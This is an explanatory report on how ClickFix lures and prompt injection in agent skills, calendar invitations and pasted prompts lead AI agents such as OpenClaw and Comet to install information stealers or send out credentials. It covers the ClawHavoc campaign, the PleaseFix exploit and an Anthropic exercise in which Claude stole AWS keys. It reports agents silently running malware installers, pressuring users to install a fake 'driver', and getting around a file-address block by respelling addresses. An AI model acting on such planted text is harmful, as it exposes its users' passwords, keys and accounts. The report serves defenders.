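# Prompt injection and ClickFix lures that install information stealers through AI agents

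## What are ClickFix, information stealers and prompt injection?

Some AI assistants now run on people's own computers, where they can read files, run commands and use the network. Since early 2026, criminals have planted instructions where such an assistant will read them, for example in an add-on its user has installed. The assistant then either installs malicious software itself or passes the instructions on to its user, who installs it. The software copies passwords, login sessions and keys from the machine and sends them to the attacker.

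This attack combines ClickFix and prompt injection, which both existed before it. ClickFix tricks people into running malware on their own computers, and was common before AI assistants were involved. Prompt injection is a weakness of language models, which may act on text that a stranger wrote. The malware is usually an information stealer. Much of the evidence on all three comes from companies that sell protection against them, and their numbers describe their own customers.

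### ClickFix, as used on people

ClickFix tricks people into running a command that downloads malware. A web page shows the victim a supposed problem, such as a document that will not open, a missing browser component or a box to tick to prove they are human. The page then tells the victim to fix it by pressing a few keys that open a system window, paste in the command and run it. Often the victim has not copied the command, because ticking the box runs a script that puts it on the clipboard. Researchers at Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found pages where the visible text looked harmless but the copy button copied something else.

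Researchers at the email-security company Proofpoint coined the name ClickFix in June 2024, according to Halcyon's *Clipboard to Encryption* (2026). Microsoft first saw the technique between March and June 2024, according to its 2025 analysis, in emails whose attachment opened a picture of a Word document with an error message over it and a button marked "How to fix". Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, lists brokers who sell access to company networks, state-backed groups and ransomware gangs among those who have since used it. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (March 2026) describes five separate clusters of activity that shared the same fake human check.

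ClickFix gets around many defences because they look for a suspicious download. Mail filters inspect attachments, browsers warn about dangerous files, and antivirus software scans a program when it lands on the disk. With ClickFix, the browser downloads nothing. The user opens a trusted system tool and runs a command in it, and the malware that follows often loads straight into memory without becoming an ordinary program file. Microsoft says such a campaign "could" get past automated defences, but it can still be detected. Security software can notice odd behaviour once the command starts, and Windows keeps a history of successful commands from its Run box, which investigators can read afterwards.

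Attackers also choose carefully which system window to send people to. Early lures used the Windows command line, which shows a warning when someone pastes several lines at once. Microsoft thinks these warnings deterred some victims. Later lures used the Run box, a small window that most people have never had a reason to open.

In May 2025 Microsoft identified a campaign against Portuguese government, finance and transport organisations that tried to install Lampion, a stealer for banking details. The target received an email with a ZIP archive. A file in the archive sent the browser to a copy of the Portuguese tax authority's site, which displayed ClickFix instructions. Anyone who followed them launched a command in PowerShell, the scripting tool that comes with Windows. The rest of the attack ran without further action from the victim. The command fetched a script, which wrote a second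 script and scheduled it for later. The second script fetched a third, much larger one, which inspected the machine, checked for antivirus software, reported to the attackers' server and scheduled a restart. After the restart another component was supposed to download Lampion, but didn't because someone had disabled that line in the attackers' code.

How much ClickFix is there? For 2025, Microsoft's Defender Experts service attributed to it 47% of its initial-access cases, meaning cases sorted by how the intruder first got in, as The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026) reports. The security company Huntress put it at 53.2% of that year's activity by malware loaders, the small programs that fetch the real malware, according to Help Net Security's *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (2026). The figures for 2026 spread more widely:

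- Blackpoint Cyber's *Blackpoint SOC Threat Pulse* (2026) has ClickFix-style attacks at more than 30% of all the incidents the company handled in the year to late June.
- Push Security, which monitors browsers, counted ClickFix as 52% of its detections in the second quarter and 67% in August, according to Centrum.cz's *Antivirus vidí prázdnou stránku, oběť past*, a Czech news report.
- Bartkus (2026), in *What's Trending*, a review of incidents at customers of the security company ReliaQuest, has ClickFix leading initial access from March to May with 14.9%.

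These numbers don't contradict each other, since they have different denominators. ReliaQuest measures the standard categories of attack that ClickFix drives, not ClickFix itself, and the 14.9% is for emailed malicious links. The companies do disagree about how the attacks reach people. Push found that four in five of the ClickFix attacks it observed came through search engines, via malicious adverts, manipulated results or hacked sites, whereas Bartkus infers a move from websites towards email. Some of this difference is probably because Push works in the browser, where it sees a lot of searching.

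One figure suggests the opposite. In Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2026, phishing rose from 7% to 23% of incidents in a year while social engineering fell from 15% to 7%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). The social engineering category evidently excludes phishing, and a ClickFix email could plausibly be counted in either, so the fall is hard to interpret. The same report, as Microsoft (2026) summarises it, still lists ClickFix among the methods that attackers use heavily against people. No single figure exists for ClickFix's share across the whole internet, but several firms with different customers all rank it at or near the top.

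### What an information stealer takes

An information stealer is malware that collects passwords, session cookies, keys, cryptocurrency wallets and files, and sends them to the attacker. Microsoft names Lumma Stealer, which runs on Windows, as the most common final payload of the ClickFix attacks it has seen. The usual example on the Mac is Atomic macOS Stealer, or AMOS. According to Bartkus, AMOS takes browser logins and session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and the contents of the keychain, Apple's built-in password store.

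A stolen password is often not enough to get into an account, because many accounts also require a second factor, such as a code from a phone. A stolen session gets around this requirement. When someone logs in, the site checks the password and the code once, then gives the browser a long random value, usually in a cookie. The browser sends this value with every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again on each page. The site treats whoever presents the value as the user. An attacker who copies it into another browser therefore needs no password and triggers no request for a second factor while the session stays valid. Help Net Security makes the same point about phishing attacks that copy the value in transit.

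A stolen session can give a thief access to much more than a mailbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Gemini and Claude Code Sites Spread Infostealers Through SEO Poisoning* (2026) describes a Windows stealer that the security company EclecticIQ analysed in May 2026. Besides browser data, it collected session material from Slack, Microsoft Teams, Discord, Zoom and several other work tools, along with VPN settings, wallets and files from cloud-storage folders. One cookie from a workplace chat tool gives the thief the internal channels, the shared files and any other services the workspace connects to. Bartkus advises ending the sessions and resetting the passwords as well as reinstalling the machine, because reinstalling alone leaves the stolen credentials valid. Some services limit the damage by ending sessions early or requiring a fresh login from an unfamiliar device.

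AMOS also shows how little of this business depends on any one way in. Its operators used to disguise it as pirated software or as a fake copy of Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac programs. Then Apple added a warning in macOS 26.4 that appears when people paste commands into the Terminal window. Bartkus reports that between March and May 2026 the attackers switched to Script Editor, another program that comes with the Mac and that does not trigger the warning. The theft itself did not change. It is the same manoeuvre as the earlier move to the Run box on Windows. (ReliaQuest calls this the first time it saw ClickFix reach the Mac. That holds for its own customers only, since Unit 42 had already found ClickFix pages for Macs in 2025.)

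The people who write stealers are often not the people who use them. Unit 42 describes Odyssey, another Mac stealer, as malware-as-a-service: an operator advertises it on criminal forums, and affiliates use it in their own campaigns. According to the operator's ads, affiliates can also request ready-made ClickFix pages. Other attackers can use kits to make these pages. Unit 42 found one such kit on an open server, active from July to early October 2025. The customer fills in a form with the page's title, its messages and the text for the clipboard, and the kit produces the fake human check. Unit 42 tied a page from that kit to at least one real campaign, which delivered a different stealer, DeerStealer.

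AMOS shows signs of a similar arrangement. A copy analysed in *OpenClaw* (2026), a report from the threat-intelligence company Intel 471, contained a user name and a build number next to the address of the server that receives the stolen data. Labels like these let an operator tell customers or campaigns apart. In the same report, Intel 471 interprets a build label in another stealer, Stealc, as a way to measure how well a particular campaign did. With this arrangement, someone with a new idea for a lure doesn't have to write any malware.

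### Lures that only borrow an AI brand

AI products are very good bait because users install many of them by pasting a command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and Gemini CLI, Google's counterpart, both run in a command-line window, and their users expect to copy a line from a web page and run it. A fake page therefore only has to look like the real instructions and include a malicious command, with no need for an error message or human check.

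EclecticIQ traced one such campaign to early March 2026. The attackers registered look-alike addresses for Gemini CLI, and later for Claude Code, and pushed them above the genuine results in search engines. The domain endings suggested to EclecticIQ that the targets were in the United States and Britain. According to SC Media's *‘Claude Code install’ search result leads to ClickFix infostealer attack*, Cyderes found a fake Claude Code page at the top of the results for that search. The page led to a stealer that ran entirely in memory and took browser passwords.

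Other attackers host their lures on the AI company's own website. In a case that Huntress calls FakeAgent, they published a malicious Claude Artifact on the genuine claude.ai domain. Artifacts are small pages that users of Anthropic's Claude can create and share. People looking for the Claude desktop program ended up with a remote-access tool, and the campaign hit 29 organisations in two days. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn Claude feature hijacked by hackers to launch major malware campaign* that shared Claude chats also made ClickFix campaigns against software developers look credible. In September, Arghire (2026) described in *Hackers Use ChatGPT Custom GPTs in ClickFix Attacks* how custom GPTs, which are personalised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build, posed as legitimate products and got users to run PowerShell commands.

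None of these lures needs prompt injection. The attacker controls the shared page, and whoever builds a custom GPT also writes its instructions, so no outsider's text has to override anything. Huntress classes the abuse of AI platforms as "overhyped, for now", even though it could profit from the alarm.

### Prompt injection

In the cases so far a person reads the attacker's text and a person runs the command. An AI system can do both.

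Prompt injection is text from someone other than the user or developer that a language model treats as an instruction. In direct injection, the text enters through the chat window, for instance when a stranger persuades a user to paste in a prepared prompt. Many writers also use "direct" for users who try to override a company's chatbot on their own initiative. In indirect injection, the model reads the text while working, for example in a web page, an email or a file in a software project. Indirect injection matters more here because the user may never see the text.

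Prompt injection is possible because a model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's rules, the user's request and a web page the user wants summarized are all in that sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give priority to the developer and the user. This helps, but the model only learns a tendency from examples. Nothing inside it checks where a sentence came from and blocks it from influencing what comes next. An attacker only needs to find a wording or a situation in which the tendency fails.

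Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and careless sites inserted that text into their own commands and ran the result. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Nobody has built an equally dependable separation into a language model, partly because users don't really want one. Someone who asks an agent to set up a project by following its installation notes wants the agent to take instructions from a file that a stranger wrote. The agent then has to judge which of those instructions serve the request, and an instruction to install a missing program first looks much the same whether it is legitimate or malicious.

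Prompt injection does not always work, so researchers measure its attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. A single success can have lasting effects because many agents keep notes between sessions. Microsoft's red team, which tests the company's own systems by attacking them, found that an attacker who can put content where an agent reads can often get it into the agent's memory too. Email was the main route the team saw (Microsoft, 2026).

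### Local agents and their skills

A chatbot that follows a stranger's instructions can write something wrong or leak the conversation. A local agent can do more harm because it runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files, run commands and use the network. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. The agent works in a loop in which the model proposes an action, ordinary software around the model carries it out, and the output goes back into the model's input for the next round. That software may first show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow the action. It may also confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach.

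OpenClaw is the local agent that appears most often in the early attacks. Peter Steinberger developed it and released it as an open-source project in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot, then Moltbot, before it became OpenClaw. Interest rose sharply in late January 2026, and by 5 March about 265,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, by Intel 471's count. In early March, Intel 471 found a copy of the OpenClaw website whose download button led to a ClickFix page and the Stealc malware. It also found an advert on X for an invented agent, "Clearl AI". Mac users who downloaded the agent got AMOS. The advert had more than a million views, but that figure doesn't measure infections. Intel 471 advised companies to keep OpenClaw off ordinary work laptops.

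An agent's own files are also worth stealing, because its settings folder may hold keys to email, cloud storage and other services. Intel 471 cites a February 2026 finding by the security company Hudson Rock that the Vidar stealer had taken a victim's OpenClaw configuration without any special module for it. The malware selected files by extension and folder name.

Agents gain new abilities through skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when it needs them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the research, define one formally as

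$$S = (C, \pi, T, R)$$

where *C* is the condition under which the skill applies, *π* is the policy that turns what the agent observes into actions, *T* is the test for when to stop, and *R* is the interface through which the agent calls the skill. A tool, in their scheme, is a single fixed operation such as writing a file. A skill can chain many tools together and decide between them. For security the important part is *π*, because the definition lets it be program code or plain English. A page of prose can be the executable part.

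People install skills written by others because good ones can improve an agent's results. In a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, curated skills raised the agents' task completion rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. Users can find skills on a registry, a public site from which they can install skills or other add-ons. Registries include skills.sh and ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw and listed more than 15,000 skills in March 2026. Attackers have also published malicious skills on registries, and some of those for OpenClaw install AMOS.

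A skill's main file, SKILL.md, contains a description and instructions for use or setup. It is an instruction file, meaning a text file that an agent reads as guidance on how to act. Another is AGENTS.md, which programmers put in a software project to tell agents how to build and test the code. Setup steps are normal in both.

If an attacker wrote the steps, the lure is the false pretext in them, such as a missing prerequisite, just as a fake human check is the lure on a web page. In an agent-run attack, the agent executes the malicious command itself, while in an agent-relayed attack, it tells the user that the step is necessary and the user runs the command. An agent-relayed attack is a form of ClickFix in which the instructions come from an assistant that the user chose and already trusts.

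## How does text that an agent reads lead to stolen passwords?

A single malicious skill can lead to either kind of attack. In February 2026 the security company Trend Micro analysed 39 OpenClaw skills that required a fake command-line tool, whose website delivered the Mac stealer AMOS. With one language model, OpenClaw sometimes installed the tool silently and sometimes kept asking its user to install it. With another model, it refused.

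For such a skill to steal passwords, eight things have to happen. The attacker plants the text, an agent reads it, a pretext makes the request look normal, and the agent decides to act on it. The malware then downloads, gets a password or a permission from the user, collects the data and uploads it. Breaking the chain early protects all the data, but breaking it late may save only part of it. Trend Micro tested the skills in its own environment and names no victims, so its analysis is good evidence of how the chain works but doesn't show how many people fell victim to it.

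### The planted text

An attacker needs a place where strangers can write and agents will read, such as the skill registry ClawHub. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). The 39 malicious skills that Trend Micro found overlapped heavily with ClawHavoc, a campaign that the security company Koi had just uncovered on ClawHub. Copies also appeared on two other registries, SkillsMP and skills.sh. ClawHub removed the skills, but their code stayed in its GitHub repository.

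The attacker doesn't have to write a skill. Later that month, someone posted fake troubleshooting tips as comments under some of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, including those for Trello and Slack. The skills were genuine, but anyone who followed the tips installed AMOS (Help Net Security, *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection*, 2026). Emails, calendar entries and project files can also carry planted text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and still loads a poisoned README file into the model's input.

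The registry could stop the attack here by checking what people publish. In Trend Micro's case, there was very little to find. The skill file contained a notice that the user must install a program first, with a link to a website. VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, rated the skill file harmless but showed 26 detections for the malware at the end of the chain. ClawHub's own scanning examined skill packages but not the comments beneath them.

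### The agent reads it

Next, a user has to install the skill, which attackers encourage with familiar names and apparent popularity. *From magic to malware* (Meller, 2026), a blog post from the password-manager company 1Password, describes a "Twitter" skill that was the most downloaded on ClawHub when Meller found it. Its overview began by listing a required component that led to an information stealer for Macs.

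Once a skill is installed, the agent's software automatically inserts its written instructions into the model's input, and the model then runs any scripts that come with them (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*). Many agents do this directly in the user's own environment. The skill can therefore reach whatever the agent can, including the user's settings files, cloud credentials and network connection, although nobody gave it permission to use any particular one. Security researchers call this ambient authority. A browser extension, by contrast, has to declare what it wants to access, and the user can refuse.

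Software can also screen text before the agent's model sees it. In Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a small, fast model can check what a tool returns. Anthropic says this adds delay and misses some attacks, but it prefers live screening because logs are of little use afterwards. If a poisoned text makes the agent send data out, the log shows an ordinary, authorised request.

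### Why "install this first" works on people and on agents

Most software needs other software, so setup notes often list prerequisites. Meller says people have learned to follow such steps quickly and don't expect a page of text to be dangerous. It also helps the attacker that the user has already chosen the skill and wants it to work. Paul McCarty, a security researcher who found 386 malicious skills on ClawHub, called the method "essentially the ClawHub version of 'ClickFix'", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*.

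Training an agent to put the user first helps most when the user's wishes conflict with a stranger's text. A crude injection makes the conflict plain by ordering the model to disregard its earlier instructions. When a skill lists malware as a prerequisite, the agent sees no such conflict, because the user asked for the skill and installing a program it requires looks like part of the job.

The same sentence therefore works whether the agent runs the command or passes it on to the user, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which will happen or which model the victim uses.

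The pretext can be checked. The 39 skills required a separate "OpenClaw" command-line program even though the agent was already running OpenClaw, and the download came from a page on a general web-hosting service. Comparing this requirement with the project's own documentation would have exposed the pretext. A careful user can do that in a minute, and so can an agent with web access if something prompts it to doubt the file.

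### The decision to act

Whether the agent acts on the text can depend on the model it uses. Trend Micro reports that OpenClaw recognised the trick and stopped installing the skill when it used Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. When it used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it either installed the tool silently or repeatedly prompted the user to install a "driver".

This comparison is often the first thing people learn about the case, but it has little evidence behind it. Trend Micro doesn't give the number of attempts for either model or describe the settings. GPT-4o was also much older than the other model, so the result is a poor basis for comparing the companies. The result does show that the choice of model can decide the outcome when the rest of the attack stays the same. Estimating how often agents fall for such text requires controlled tests with many attempts.

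A more capable model can make an agent easier to exploit if it isn't also more cautious. Trend Micro notes that the agent can run the malicious command itself if its model is capable enough to use the tool but doesn't recognize the link as suspicious. A weaker agent would have to leave the copying and pasting to its user, who might refuse.

The software around the model can also refuse to run the command or ask the user to approve it first. Meller wants agents to block commands by default. That default would make them much less useful, though, since many people install OpenClaw so that it will run commands for them.

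### The download

The fake tool's website offered a command whose main part was encoded to look like a random string of letters. The decoded command fetched a script from the attackers' server and ran it. The script then saved AMOS to the disk as a single program file that works on Macs with Intel or Apple chips. Meller found nearly the same sequence behind the Twitter skill, where the script also removed the mark that macOS attaches to downloaded files so that Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks new programs, would not examine the malware.

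The attack requires an agent that can run commands and connect to an unknown server. A sandbox can block that connection. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder but blocks network access by default, so a command inside it could not fetch the script. This protection works only if the sandbox is on and the user does not grant an exception.

If the file does arrive, antivirus software may catch it. Trend Micro says its real-time scan identifies and quarantines this malware. Trend Micro sells the scanner, but the 26 VirusTotal detections suggest that many competing products would have recognised the file too. macOS also rejected the program when Trend Micro tested it. The program had only an ad-hoc signature, which developers use for testing and which doesn't tie it to any registered developer. But according to Trend Micro, a user who insisted on running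 the skill could still get to the next stage.

### The password window

The malware then displayed a window that looked like a system request and asked for the user's password. Whatever the user typed went to the attackers. On a Mac, the login password normally also opens the keychain, which stores the user's other saved passwords.

After asking for the password, the malware requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. This would let it use Finder to access the user's files. Trend Micro notes that OpenClaw users may have already granted this permission. Someone who uses an agent to tidy folders has good reason to grant it, and the malware can then skip a request that might have aroused suspicion.

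Even when the agent had run the installer on its own, a person still had to type the password, because an agent can't enter one it doesn't know. For an ordinary user, this window is probably the clearest chance to stop the attack, since it requires them to act. But genuine installers also require the password, and a user who has just told an agent to set up a new skill may expect the request.

### Collection and upload

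With the password and the permission in hand, AMOS went through the machine. Trend Micro lists what it took:

- the user's name and password for the Mac;
- documents, spreadsheets, PDFs, text files and configuration files from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders;
- passwords, certificates and private keys from Apple's keychain, and the database files of KeePass, a password manager;
- notes from Apple's Notes app;
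- a description of the computer's hardware and software.

Trend Micro analysed the program's code and found that it could also read data stored by 19 browsers, including passwords, cookies and saved credit cards. It could read Telegram and Discord messages, and files from 150 cryptocurrency wallets and another 17 desktop wallet programs. It could not restart itself after a reboot, so it had to finish the theft in one run, although some AMOS versions can leave behind a doctored copy of a wallet program.

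AMOS did not steal .env files, the plain text files in which programmers keep a project's settings, very often including keys for AI services and databases. Attackers who spread malware through an AI agent might be expected to want those keys most of all, and Trend Micro could not explain the omission. The simplest guess is that the developers of AMOS chose its list of file types with ordinary Mac users in mind, and that the people who wrote the skills only rented the malware. The Hacker News reported that in the same month Koi found another ClawHub skill, which sent OpenClaw's own .env file to the skill's author.

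AMOS compressed what it had collected into a ZIP file and sent it to the attackers' server in an ordinary web request, with a user number and a build label attached. Blocking that server, or allowing connections only to approved addresses, would have stopped the upload. Trend Micro's monitoring service raised an alert about the outgoing archive. An alert at this stage may come too late to stop the upload, and the victim then has to replace every credential AMOS collected.

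### When the agent only passes the instruction on

In the agent-relayed variant, the chain begins and ends the same way, but the user runs the command. Meller argues that an agent that can't run commands can still do harm by making a risky step seem normal. The agent might summarise a malicious prerequisite as the standard installation step and encourage the user to paste the command. Its summary is likely to be clearer and more polite than the attacker's page, and it leaves out any clumsy detail that might have put the user off. Trend Micro saw GPT-4o keep prompting the user, a form of pressure that a web page can't apply.

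A sandbox doesn't help when the user pastes a command into the Terminal, because the command runs outside the sandbox with all the user's rights. No approval prompt appears either, because the agent hasn't asked to do anything. Apple's warning for commands pasted into Terminal might work, though, whereas an agent that runs a command through its own software doesn't paste anything. The user can also inspect the command, but that only helps people who can read it, and part of the command Trend Micro found was encoded and couldn't be understood by looking at it.

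A user may read the skill's page and follow it without any agent, in which case the attack is ordinary ClickFix hosted on a registry. It is often hard to tell afterwards which of the three variants took place, because they leave much the same traces on the disk.

### Theft without malware

Attackers built information stealers because they once had no other way to search a stranger's computer. A local agent can already search the computer it runs on, so an attacker who can steer the agent can make it find the secrets and send them without a download, a password window or a stealer.

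The security company Zenity (2026) announced such an attack on 3 March 2026 under the name PleaseFix, which it presents as the successor to ClickFix. The target was Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how the attacker first sends a calendar invitation to a job interview. The visible part looks normal, but below a long stretch of blank lines are instructions for the agent to visit another website to accept the meeting. When the user asks Comet to accept, it visits the site, where further instructions lead it to open folders on the user's computer, find a file of credentials and read it. Comet then opens a web address on the attacker's server with the file's contents written into the address, which the browser handles like any other page load.

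In what Zenity calls "intent collision", the agent merges the user's harmless request and the attacker's instructions into one plan, and no longer treats opening a private file as a separate decision. The prerequisite in a malicious skill works in much the same way. In one version of the attack, Comet issued a warning only after it had sent the data. In another, which ran entirely in the background, it gave no warning.

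Zenity also showed that an attack could reach the victim's password manager. If the user had left the 1Password extension unlocked, an attacker could make Perplexity's Comet browser use it to steal individual passwords or take over the whole account. The attack did not rely on a flaw in 1Password, which confirmed that the cause was how Comet ran its agent. The Decoder reported that both companies had shipped fixes, but that users had to turn some of them on.

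Zenity ran the demonstration on its own accounts with dummy credentials. It had refined its text for as long as it liked against a copy of the victim's setup, and it published no success rate. It also sells protection for agents. But by Zenity's account, Perplexity reproduced the attack and classed it as critical, so the weakness was real. Zenity calls the attack "zero-click" because the user never approves the theft, although the user still has to ask the agent to handle the invitation.

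Perplexity's first fix was a block in the browser's code that barred the agent from local file addresses, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that it worked. Zenity's later summary, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, reports that Zenity then got around the block twice by writing the addresses differently. The block failed because it recognised only certain spellings of an address, whereas an operating system that denies a program access to a folder does so however the request is spelled. The summary also extends the attack family to agents in five browsers, including Chrome and Edge.

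A person can also give the agent the injected text. During an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt and asked for help running it. The colleague pasted it into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step asked the agent to read the file that holds the keys to Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times.

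*PromptFix*, a post by Rebholz for a company that sells agent monitoring, compares this to ClickFix with a prompt in place of the command. The comparison is fair, except that most people can't read a ClickFix command, while this prompt was in plain English and still worked. Anthropic says the safeguards in its model look for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request. It says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A limit outside the model would have worked, such as a rule that denies the agent access to the key file or one that blocks the outgoing request.

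By August 2026 criminals were using the malware-free method too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on a campaign that Zenity found on skills.sh. The attackers published harmless copies of existing skills under similar names. Once enough people had installed them, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect server keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment files, and to send them off with a description of the machine. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but Zenity could not say how many victims there were. Chen and colleagues had already studied 17,022 skills from SkillsMP and found a few that exposed credentials through written instructions alone, with no program code. These were 3.1% of the cases they identified.

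This variant uses no malicious program for antivirus software to find or Gatekeeper to check, and the user never sees a password window. But the agent must find the secret, read it and send it to the attacker, and a cautious model may refuse at any of these steps. To get a stealer installed, the attacker only has to trick the agent once. The stealer also comes with tested code for opening 19 kinds of browser store, while an agent would have to improvise. Both methods will probably stay in use, with malware targeting data that the computer encrypts and injected agents targeting keys that developers leave in unencrypted files.

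### What thieves look for on a computer that runs an agent

AI agents leave data on disk that most computers didn't hold two years ago, and thieves want it however they got into the machine. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) catalogues what four coding agents store, including Codex, Claude Code and the Cursor editor. Kramer's tool of the same name finds these files for security teams authorized to test a machine.

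The most direct target is the agent's login token, which works much like a session cookie. Codex and Claude Code can both keep theirs in files in the user's home folder. Such a file may hold an access token, which works until it expires, and a refresh token, which a thief can sometimes exchange for new access tokens. How long the thief can keep doing this depends on the service. Stolen tokens are worth money right away because they let someone else use a paid AI service at the victim's expense.

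*Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026) quotes a warning email from Anthropic, which told users that someone was stealing Claude login sessions with common infostealers and using up the accounts' capacity. Users who had switched on automatic top-ups could be charged for the extra usage. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions and removed the saved payment cards. It also wrote that it had no reason to think the malware had come through Claude, so these thefts are not evidence of attacks through agents.

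Thieves can steal more than the agent's own login. SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) reports that a coding agent typically holds database passwords and access to code repositories, cloud accounts, and the systems that build and release software during a working session. A thief with these credentials can reach a company's whole path from source code to finished product, rather than the single account that a stolen mail password opens. According to SOCRadar, which sells monitoring of criminal markets, stealers infect people more or less at random, and thieves sell the data from each machine as a package. Buyers then search the packages for the company or service they want, so someone can lose a valuable token without having been targeted.

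An agent's settings files can contain keys, particularly for connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. Rubín, in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, cautions that stealing such a file doesn't automatically unlock every connected service, because some use short-lived credentials or ask for a fresh login. The settings also record which folders the agent trusts, which commands it may run without asking and how strict its sandbox is. Kramer notes that an intruder could use this information to find places where the agent has wider access than the intruder's own program.

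Conversation logs can also expose secrets, because developers paste error messages, internal addresses and sometimes passwords into an agent, and the transcript keeps them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says OpenClaw's session logs stay on disk indefinitely unless the user sets them to rotate. Secrets can get into these logs without anyone pasting them. Chen and colleagues found that 73.5% of the accidental leaks in the skills they studied came from debugging output. The skill prints a key while it runs, and the agent's software feeds the printed text back to the model. A thief who reads the logs also learns what the victim is working on and which systems matter, which would otherwise take days to find out.

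When Vidar took an OpenClaw user's settings in February, it also took the agent's memory files and soul.md, a file that describes how the agent should behave. Hudson Rock, which found the theft, says the memory files probably held daily logs of the person's activities, private messages and calendar. Vidar also took a token for the program that controls the agent and a private key that identifies the device. The token lets someone take over the agent remotely if its network port is open to the outside. Hudson Rock described what a thief could do with the stolen data but did not report that anyone had done it.

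Hudson Rock predicted that stealers would soon get modules made for agents, and within months they did. *Cracking Kynx*, published by SOCRadar in August, describes Kynx, a stealer promoted on a Turkish game-cheating forum that has a module for eight AI coding tools. Another new stealer, Aoki, took browser data and wallets in its earlier versions. By October it was also collecting tokens and settings for Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and GitHub Copilot, according to Symantec research reported in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026). Rubín, who works for the antivirus company Gen Digital, explains that this spread so fast because many stealers fetch their list of target folders from the operator's server. Adding a new agent can therefore require changing only one line, and the change can reach computers infected long before.

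## Which attacks of this kind have been seen?

Criminals have been planting instructions for local agents since at least late January 2026. By the end of November, security companies had documented four large campaigns and a few incidents on single computers. The campaigns have totals of up to 14 million downloads, but the companies that found them can't say how many people lost data. The evidence from single computers is better because, in the two clearest cases, a security company was monitoring the machine at the time.

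The cases also include two kinds of attack. In some, the attacker's text got an agent or a person to start the malware. In others, the malware was in the skill's code and ran when someone installed or used the skill, regardless of the text.

### ClawHavoc

The first large campaign appeared on the ClawHub skill registry. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and the OpenClaw bot he uses at work went through all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones (Koi, 2026). Yomtov checked every finding, and 335 of the skills appeared to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

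The 335 skills had professional-looking documentation that listed prerequisites. Windows users had to download an archive from GitHub, unpack it with a password and run the program inside, a trojan that recorded keystrokes. The password kept antivirus scanners from inspecting the archive's contents. Mac users had to copy a script from a code-sharing site into the Terminal, and the script installed AMOS. Criminals rent AMOS on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi, so the attackers needed little more than the rental fee and some GitHub accounts.

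The attackers chose names that OpenClaw users might search for. Of these, 111 were for cryptocurrency tools, 57 for YouTube utilities and 34 for trading bots for the prediction market Polymarket, and 29 were misspellings of ClawHub's name. The Hacker News connects the focus on Macs with reports that people were buying Mac Minis to run OpenClaw around the clock.

The sources disagree about whether the text was meant for people or for agents. The Mac instructions ask the reader to visit a page and paste something into a window, as instructions for a person would. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer-emergency team, compares the method to ClickFix, as does the Chinese security company Antiy. But Unit 42 describes prerequisites that instructed the agent to decode and run a remote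 program. Levi, a researcher who found nine malicious skills on the registry on 1 February, thought they were the first documented attack designed to compromise agents through the text that agents read. Both accounts can be right, because the wording varied and Trend Micro saw similar skills work in both ways.

Of the six skills outside the campaign, three were crypto-trading skills that required a fake login tool. On the Mac, their command contacted the same server as ClawHavoc's, so Koi could reasonably have counted them as part of the campaign. Two others did search Polymarket, but code hidden among hundreds of working lines gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search. The sixth was the supposed weather tool that sent OpenClaw's settings file to the skill's author. The Polymarket and weather skills needed no false instructions.

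Other companies counted the same wave at different moments and got different totals:

- ThaiCERT's notice has more than 230 skills for the period from 27 January to 1 February.
- The research team OpenSourceMalware dates the first 28 skills to 27–29 January and counts 386 in a second wave, from 31 January to 2 February.
- Koi had raised its own total from 341 to 824 by 16 February, when ClawHub listed more than 10,700 skills. The new finds included fake security scanners.

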